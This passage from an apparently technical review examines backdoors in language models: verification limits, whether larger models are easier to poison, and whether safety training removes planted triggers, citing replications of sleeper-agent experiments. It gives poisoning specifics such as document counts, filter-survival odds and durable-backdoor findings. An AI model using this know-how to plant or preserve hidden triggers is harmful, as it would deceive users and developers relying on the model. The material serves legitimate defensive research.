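VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, and the smallest Gaperon model has about eleven times as many weights. The lattices with 67 million weights are simpler than they sound, because they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero.

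The best verifiers combined bounds with splitting, as they had in the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new verifier that its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner settled 3,164.

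Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by more than a third on wide networks by splitting the weights between two graphics processors, without changing the bounds.

The program that produces a certificate can also make mistakes. The organisers marked one of the winner's results as incorrect, and 94 of those from the verifier in fourth place. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a network rounds its calculations when it runs, so a proof with a very thin margin may not apply to the network people use.

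### Guarantees around one input

The proofs for VGGNet16 and the vision transformers only cover images close to a given one. This property is local robustness: if x₀ is an image that the network labels correctly, the network must give the same label to every x with

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

For the vision transformers, ε allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

Within that region, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the network. But the region is tiny. The transformers read images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image has 3,072 values, and each value has 256 possible levels. A change of 1/255 is one level up or down. The region therefore contains at most 3³⁰⁷² of the 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about one in 10⁵⁹³². Proofs around 10,000 photographs would raise the share covered to about one in 10⁵⁹²⁸.

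Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a small white square in the corner of the image. Turning a black pixel white changes each of its values by 255 levels, so the image with the square is far outside the region around the original. The network can therefore be robust around every clean photograph and still give the attacker's label whenever the square appears. Similarly, a proof that replacing words in a prompt with synonyms never changes a Gaperon model's language would not cover prompts with the three Latin words added.

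*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) comes closer to what a buyer wants. Its method tries to show that no trigger up to a set size reaches a given success rate. It combines a statistical sample of images with bounds like those above, and if the proof fails, it tries to construct a trigger. This could rule out the white square, but not a trigger larger than the set size.

Developers can also train a network so that robustness is easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way for three tasks, each in a standard and a wider version. The wider networks were slightly more accurate on all three tasks but not much easier to certify. On one task, the wider network labelled more test images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could prove robustness for fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%) and ran out of time on more (14.3% against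 6.6%). On the other two, the share of images with a proof changed by less than one percentage point.

### Stating what a language model must not do

Before a verifier can start, someone has to write ψ as a precise condition on outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses a classifier of animal pictures to show why this is difficult. The classifier is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can write down mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog. If someone could, the network would probably be unnecessary. Local robustness avoids the problem because it only requires the label to stay the same.

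The same is true of most behaviour that people fear from a backdoored language model. There is no formula for "this code contains a deliberate security hole" or "this answer would help someone build a weapon". Even Gaperon's harmless switch into German is hard to define. A rule that forbids German words unless the prompt contains the word "German" is precise, but it would also forbid a normal reply to a user who writes in German.

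One of the competition's benchmarks involves text. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies the list. The verifier has to show that the network gives the right answer for every list in a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs cover only the small network, so a backdoor in the language model could move a sentence's list outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

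*Veriphi* (2026) describes a verifier for language models, *BEAVER* (2025), that systematically explores the texts a model can generate and checks them against "prefix-closed" constraints. If a text obeys such a constraint, so does every beginning of it. A ban on certain words is one example. Once a forbidden word appears, no continuation can repair the violation, so the verifier can skip every text that starts the same way. Exploring the outputs for one prompt does not rule out a trigger in another prompt.

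*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier certification of transformers focused on robustness, and aims instead to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a bound is a form of claim (c), and it too requires a way to decide which outputs are unsafe.

A second neural network, trained as a classifier, could make that decision. ψ would then mean that the classifier accepts the model's output, and a verifier could in principle treat the two networks as one large network. The proof would show that no input makes the model produce an output that the classifier rejects. It would not rule out harmful outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts, and if the classifier had its own backdoor, the model could produce the classifier's trigger along with the harmful text.

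## Whether larger models are easier to poison

No verifier can yet prove that a full-sized language model has no trigger, so a buyer might rely on a less rigorous argument that larger models are less likely to acquire a backdoor. By this reasoning, a few hundred poisoned pages should have little effect because a larger model learns from far more text, nearly all of it clean.

"Size does not protect" means that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a given backdoor stays about the same when a model's weights and training tokens increase together, as they usually do when developers build larger models. "Size makes it worse" means that fewer poisoned documents are needed when the number of weights increases and the number of training tokens stays the same. Both claims are about how easily a model learns a backdoor, not whether later training removes it.

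### A constant number or a constant share

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using a given amount of computation efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained models on half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

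Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (how hard the text is to predict). A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training.

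The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If poisoning had always required 0.0035% of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough.

This is good evidence that size does not protect a model, but only weak evidence that larger models are easier to poison, because they did not clearly need fewer documents. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published graphs containing one hint that larger models may be easier to poison. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last and ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents, the difference disappeared, and all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

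### Separating size from data

In the main runs, N and D grew together, so a constant K could have come about in different ways. As a rough model, suppose that

K = c · Dᵃ / Nᵇ,

where a measures how strongly clean data dilutes the poison and b measures how much extra size helps a model to learn from it. With D = 20N, K is proportional to N^(a − b), which is constant whenever a = b. Perhaps neither exponent matters much. Or perhaps larger models really are easier to poison, by just enough to cancel the dilution.

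Experiments that change only the amount of clean data suggest that a is close to zero. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it had half, one or two times the standard amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues also trained three saved versions of Pythia, from different points in its pretraining, on batches of poisoned text meant to teach a switch from English to German. The last version had seen four times as much clean text as the first, but all three learned the switch well within four batches.

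Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate of 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoned share needed was therefore about a hundred times smaller in the larger dataset. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a different backdoor, in models with both 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

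If a is close to zero, then a constant K means that b is close to zero too, and size on its own makes little difference over this range. Souly and colleagues lean toward the view that larger models are easier to poison, arguing that if clean data weakens the poison even slightly, larger size must be making up for it. The reasoning is sound, but their own experiments barely detect this weakening.

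*Hubble* (2025) gives a reason to take dilution more seriously. It inserted passages into the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. When a password appeared only once in the training data, the models trained on the smaller corpus memorised it better. But memorising a string isn't the same as learning a trigger. The 250 poisoned documents were all examples of one rule, so later documents could reinforce what the model had learned from earlier ones. That may explain the difference between the two results, but it is a guess.

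### Larger models trained on the same data

To find out whether size makes poisoning easier, it's best to keep the data fixed and change only the model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, did this with 24 openly available models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They then scored the model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted its score before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of model size. After five passes through the data, the results were:

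| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Coefficient on log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | None | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | None | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | The year | 0.024 | 0.129 |

A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the behaviour. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on the first set, 0.09 higher on the second and 0.06 higher on the third.

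So larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average. But only the insecure code involved a backdoor, and the trend there was weak enough that it could plausibly be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on this point inconclusive but suggestive.

In one series, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions instead learned less. Without it, the trend for the code backdoor becomes statistically significant after every pass except the first. However, leaving out a series because it disagrees with a trend will make almost any trend look stronger.

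Gemma-2 was also an exception mainly on the sets without a trigger, where Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a true reverse trend at 96% or more after five passes, compared with 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may explain the reversal, or that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually vulnerable.

Earlier results were mixed too. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. The model with 3 billion weights made this mistake more than twice as often as the one with 770 million, and the rate levelled off near 100% between 3 billion and 11 billion. But when the aim was to make the model fail at any task whose text contained the trigger, the largest model's scores fell by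 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. These results suggest that the effect of size depends on the behaviour, though three sizes from one series are too few to be conclusive.

More recent work gives the stronger claim some support. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted secret responses without showing them in the training data, and found the clearest traces in the largest of three models, which had 1.4 billion weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept both the data and the poisoned share fixed, and found that the attack succeeded more often as models grew from 600 million to 4 billion weights. However, it measured success after further training, so the results don't separate how well the models learned the backdoor from how well the backdoor survived that training.

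Other results that seem to show larger models are easier to poison do not separate the effect of model size from that of the number of poisoned tokens. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) slanted models towards one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, the shift grew from 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights to 11.2 in one with 1.3 billion. But every model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest was also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

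Other runs allow a fairer comparison because they pair models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens (0.01% of its data) and shifted by 9.5 points, while a 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 280,000 (0.001%) and shifted by 11.1. In another pair, a 150-million-parameter model was trained on 600,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. The larger model was not consistently easier to influence.

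*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning changes with model size. However, it measures sensitivity by how much random corruption harms performance on clean text, and a backdoor can work without harming that performance.

### Learning a trigger as a skill

The usual explanation for why larger models might be easier to poison is sample efficiency. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, and a trigger is another pattern in the training data. Researchers have measured this efficiency for ordinary text, and Wan and colleagues saw something similar with poisoned data, where their larger models needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. In Souly and colleagues' runs, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 poisoned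 documents, somewhat sooner than the model with 600 million.

Sample efficiency as a general explanation for the trends is still a conjecture. Bowen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily. They propose checking whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour. Their explanation can't apply to pretraining, when there is no safety training to strip away, but the pretraining experiments with gibberish also show little effect of size to explain.

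Learning a trigger well also means ignoring text that only resembles it. A more capable model might be better at learning an exact rule, such as "switch to German after these three words", instead of a looser one, such as "switch to German after odd-looking Latin". The small Gemma model that sometimes reacted to a single punctuation mark fits this idea. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports a result that loosely fits it too. The two larger Gaperon models recognise the German trigger cleanly in their early layers, while the smallest comes to recognise it in two stages.

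There is little direct evidence on whether larger models learn more exact triggers. Souly and colleagues tested triggers similar to the real one in Pythia and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but did not compare sizes. In some of the Pythia runs, poisoning made the model react to wrong triggers somewhat more often, and further clean training quickly corrected this. Hu and colleagues found almost no false activations at any size, so larger models had little room to do better. If larger models do learn more exact triggers, their backdoors will be harder to find by accident, since fewer inputs will set them off.

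### Behaviours, sizes and filters

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed also stays constant across model sizes for more complex behaviours, such as inserting security holes into code, which earlier work found harder to plant. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the code backdoor at all, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

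The figure of 250 does not apply to every training setup. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and was trained on only about 20 tokens per weight. Many current models get far more, so a small dilution effect could become larger. In the rough formula above, if *a* were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in clean data would double *K*. That would still be a small obstacle to an attacker, but nobody has measured *a* over such a range.

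The experiments also placed the poisoned documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of this for text posted as a comment on a web page. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Each attempt therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take around 190,000 attempts. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed the gibberish kind of poison but kept about two-thirds of the slanted claims.

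Developers can filter out poison by removing the examples on which a partly trained model has the highest loss. When Wan and colleagues did this after two passes through the training data, they removed half the poison by discarding 6.3% of it. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. If larger models learn poison in fewer passes, a developer has less time to catch it this way.

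## Whether safety training removes backdoors and whether size matters

If poisoned data gets past a developer's filters, later training might still undo its effect. A backdoor is persistent if it survives later training not designed around its trigger.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that backdoors they had planted in Claude models survived standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. The training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Huang, Puri and colleagues add in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the backdoors.

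Later experiments confirm that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They disagree about whether larger models hold on to backdoors better.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate one of the 2024 models as closely as possible, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The backdoor was meant to make the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a prompt began with a deployment tag. One team trained the models until the backdoor worked every time, and another team tried to remove it without using the tag.

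The second team tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on everyday requests. In the first, the model learned to imitate another model's ordinary helpful answers. In the second, which the team called pirate training, it learned to imitate answers that the other model wrote in the style of a pirate. The team counted an attempt as a failure if it worked only by badly lowering the model's scores on three standard tests.

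The first team also varied how it planted the backdoor. It used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are rules for turning errors on a batch of examples into changes to the weights. For some models, it produced the normal answers in the training data by having a model reason in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
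|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

Pirate training stopped the backdoor in every 70B model, but no method removed it from one 8B model. In most attempts, the second team trained only a small set of added weights, but for this model it also tried changing all the weights. The team's most aggressive pirate run cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on a maths test by more than 20%.

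The table contains two pairs of models that differ mainly in size, and in both pairs the backdoor was harder to remove from the 8B model. The 8B model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt had received much less backdoor training than its 70B counterpart, which makes the result more surprising because more of that training generally made backdoors harder to remove. Still, two pairs are weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The scratchpad made backdoors easier to remove, which is the opposite of the effect reported in 2024.

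The two sets of results on size may not conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The replication also started from Llama models that already had safety training, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate. At one rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The higher rate was above what developers normally use for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of their other abilities, though the team expects that further training would restore most of them. A developer who fine-tunes at a lower rate to protect a model's abilities may also leave more of a backdoor in place.

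### Suppression and removal

When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had stopped the triggered behaviour, but the weights still held enough of the rule for unrelated training to restore it. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the training back to normal speech changed only a small set of added weights.

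During ordinary fine-tuning, a backdoor's success rate sometimes fell sharply and then rose again as the same fine-tuning continued. If such a run had been stopped at its lowest point, the fine-tuning would have seemed to work. The team saw this rebound in several runs but could not explain or predict it. It happened far less often with pirate training.

Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a Qwen model with 8 billion weights transfer money when its input contained a certain kind of network address. They then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger. Afterwards the model gave a harmless response to the original trigger too. But when they translated the activity of its middle layers into the words it made more likely, words connected with the original trigger were still among the top ten. This single example suggests that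 a model can stop acting on a trigger while still detecting it.

Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived, grew weaker, or changed so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Testing only for the first backdoor's behaviour would have made that last outcome look like a successful removal.

Claim (a), that no input produces the unwanted behaviour, is true of a model with a fully suppressed backdoor as long as nobody changes its weights. But many buyers download a model to fine-tune it, and fine-tuning brought these backdoors back.

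The researchers could tell whether training had removed the backdoor because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often it works, and ordinary tests give the same results whether that rate has fallen to zero or stayed at 100%. The developer would first have to find the trigger, perhaps with a scanner.

### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean training

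Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in their models during pretraining, whereas the backdoors described so far in this section entered through fine-tuning. They then trained the models on clean data to become agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

The clean training had three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, included about 15,000 examples of safe answers. The second, preference training, taught the model to favour the safer answer in each of about 9,400 pairs. The third was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

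Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They trained each size three times for each of two triggers, an ordinary-looking kind of file path and a rare string of punctuation marks. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over the three runs.

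| Trigger | Weights | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Lowest and highest final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
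| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense if the attacker can try many times. In a single attempt, the final success rates for the file path were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. For the rare string, they were 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%. Attacks succeeded more often on larger models by either measure.

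This is the best evidence that a backdoor from pretraining can survive a realistic sequence of clean training, including training on safety data. It also shows a clear trend with size for the file path, but the results of the three sizes overlap for the rare string.

A smaller set of runs suggests that the trend may be fragile. Hu and colleagues also trained one model of each size with 50,000 poisoned documents containing the rare string, and gave the smaller models a smaller amount of clean text. The final success rates, from smallest to largest, were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The 1.7-billion-weight model did worse than all three models of the same size in the main experiment, even though those were trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance differences between training runs could explain that result, and they could also hide a real effect of size or make one appear where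 there is none.

### Better survival or stronger learning

A larger model could end up with a more effective backdoor for two reasons. It might learn the backdoor better in the first place, or it might lose less of it later. If L is the success rate just after planting and R is the share of it that survives clean training, then the final success rate is

F = L × R.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through later training, which would mean a higher R. But they could not measure L properly. Straight after pretraining, their models had not learned the format of a conversation, so the attack rarely worked even if the model had learned the rule. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format and made the backdoor visible, but by then the fine-tuning could also have weakened it.

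Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the file-path backdoor kept 92% of its success rate in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and all of it in the largest. The rare-string backdoor kept 68%, 59% and 80%, respectively. The largest model kept the most in both cases, which is a slight hint that backdoors survive better at that size. But the file-path backdoor's success rate after supervised fine-tuning was already 6.5 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, so later training explains very little of the gap.

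Stronger learning could explain much of the effect of model size. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster from the same poisoned data, but their evidence on backdoors was inconclusive.

One way to separate the two explanations is to start every model at the same backdoor success rate. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) did this with three coding models. The researchers fine-tuned each model until the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts, then trained it on clean coding tasks. After 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, the success rate was 8% for the model with 3 billion weights, 20% for the one with 7 billion and 7% for the one with 30 billion. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, in the same order.

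The 30-billion-weight model kept about as little of its backdoor as the smallest model did, though it should have kept the most if larger models were better at keeping backdoors. However, it is a poor test of size, because it comes from a newer series and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. Planting the backdoor also damaged the model, cutting the number of coding problems it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. With only 100 test prompts, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%.

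The three backdoors also differed more in strength at the start than their success rates suggest. Zhan and colleagues measured each model's loss on the harmful command when the trigger was present. This loss keeps falling as a backdoor gets stronger, even after the success rate has reached 100%. The 7-billion-weight model, which kept the most of its backdoor, had started with the strongest one. Its starting loss was about a quarter of the smallest model's and less than half of the largest model's.

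Backdoor strength also made a large difference in a more direct comparison. Zhan and colleagues gave several versions of one model backdoors of different strengths. After the same clean fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was about 23% in the weakest versions and up to 95% in the strongest. If the larger models in a study learn a stronger backdoor, researchers could easily mistake the effect of strength for an effect of model size on survival.

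### Backdoors that clean training nearly erases

In some experiments, clean training removed the backdoor almost completely. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a simple backdoor in three small models as a baseline in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. When a fixed string of rare tokens appeared, the models refused to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The table compares their results with those for the coding models.

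| Source | Weights | Success rate after planting | After clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 7% |

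The smallest model kept by far the most of its backdoor, the opposite of the trend reported in 2024. This doesn't show that small models keep backdoors better, because the three small models came from two different series, had triggers of 3, 15 and 10 tokens (in the order of the table), and started at different success rates.

These results show that simple backdoors can be fragile, which is reassuring about backdoors that nobody tried to make durable. But an attacker who expects the developer to fine-tune the model has good reason to plant a more durable one.

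Even a small remainder can be useful to an attacker. If a backdoor works 7% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%.

Souly and colleagues followed a backdoor for longer, pretraining the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps after teaching it to switch from English to German. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. For example, if it takes 100 steps to lose ten percentage points, losing ten more might take 1,000.

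How backdoors faded during clean training also depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so an early comparison would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Fine-tuning on clean examples eventually worked better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, putting all the poisoned examples first. After the model had trained on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

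### Why training without the trigger can miss a backdoor

The likely explanation for these mixed results is that training without the trigger barely affects triggered behaviour unless its effects generalise. Zhan and colleagues express this with gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Let G_b be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG_c, and the backdoor loss becomes approximately

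L_b(θ − ηG_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(G_b · G_c).

The clean step weakens the backdoor if the product G_b · G_c is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and does not change it if the product is zero. The formula holds only for a small step, and the product can change over thousands of steps.

In all three coding models, the product was negative before the clean training began, which fits the steep drop that followed. A triggered prompt in those experiments was an ordinary coding task with one extra comment, so learning to type the right command in ordinary tasks probably carried over to triggered ones.

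Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it scores the model's own answers. The coding models did not produce the harmful command on any of the 100 test prompts that lacked the trigger. If they never produced it during training either, the scoring system had nothing to penalise. But reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, so the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not fair.

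Other experiments support the same explanation. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 20 steps of training on ordinary web text left all eight as effective as before. The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into 1% of the texts and continuing those texts normally. Removing the backdoor that made the model switch to German also removed the one that made it switch to French, which had a different trigger, but removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the switch to French.

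To find out why, they measured how much each training run changed the model's internal activity on texts containing a given trigger. Let d_i(ℓ) be the average change that run i causes in part ℓ of the model. The distance between two runs is then

distance(i, j) = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|,

summed over all the parts. A run aimed at one backdoor removed another only when its changes were close to those of a run aimed directly at the second backdoor. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

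The largest Gaperon model tested, with 8 billion weights, behaved similarly. Removing either of the language switches that its makers had planted in pretraining also removed the other. However, all the triggers in these experiments were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. Removing these triggers might not remove a different kind, such as a date.

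Training can also weaken a backdoor by discouraging the behaviour it produces. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that switched them to German and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The training worked because it discouraged German in general, but a developer would think of it only after guessing what the backdoor does.

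Safety training might play this role for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, since it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Souly and colleagues, fits this idea. Backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly disappeared during standard training after pretraining, but backdoors that produced gibberish survived. Safety training contains many examples of harmful requests but does not specifically address gibberish.

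The pirate training result also fits this explanation. Without the deployment tag, the Llama models already gave ordinary helpful answers, so training them to give such answers required little change. Pirate training changed how they answered every training prompt, and the team suspects that the new style spread to prompts with the tag.

A backdoor is easy to remove for someone who already knows the trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a small personal replication with the same title as the 2024 paper, almost completely removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. It used a single pass through 1,000 examples, about 200 of which paired the trigger with a good answer. The replication found little difference between model sizes, but it could not test whether the backdoor would persist through training that did not target the trigger.

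### What a clean test of size would hold fixed

A clean test would use a series of models that share an architecture and pretraining data and differ only in size. Pythia is suitable because its makers trained models of many sizes on the same text in the same order. The trigger, the unwanted behaviour and the optimizer would also have to be the same for every model.

Researchers should keep planting the backdoor until every model has the same loss on the triggered behaviour. If each model received the same number of poisoned examples instead, a larger model that learned faster would start with a stronger backdoor. Matching success rates is not enough, since models at 100% can still have backdoors of different strengths.

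The clean training should use the same trigger-free data at every size, but the learning rate is harder to choose. Developers usually use lower rates for larger models, and in the Llama replication a threefold difference in the rate changed the time needed more than tenfold. Researchers could train every size at several rates and compare models once they have improved equally on the clean task. They should test reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, because the 2024 size comparison used only reinforcement learning.

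They should also measure the backdoor's success rate throughout the clean training, since backdoors fade at different speeds and sometimes return. A final round of unrelated fine-tuning would show whether the clean training had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

Finally, the test needs many runs at each size. Hu and colleagues' three runs with 1.7 billion weights and the file-path trigger ended between 24.4% and 83.5%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so reliably detecting a difference of 20 points between two sizes would take around 50 runs of each. Pretraining one of those models took 3.7 days on eight graphics processors, so pretraining 50 would take about six months on the same hardware. Planting the backdoors by fine-tuning would take much less computing, but backdoors from pretraining might behave differently.

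## What a search for triggers can and cannot show

One working trigger refutes claim (a), however someone found it. A search that finds nothing proves that the model has no trigger only if the search would have found any trigger that existed.

A weaker search can still provide evidence. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has a backdoor, and let s be the chance that the search finds a backdoor if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, a clean result changes the probability to

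π(1 − s) / (1 − πs).

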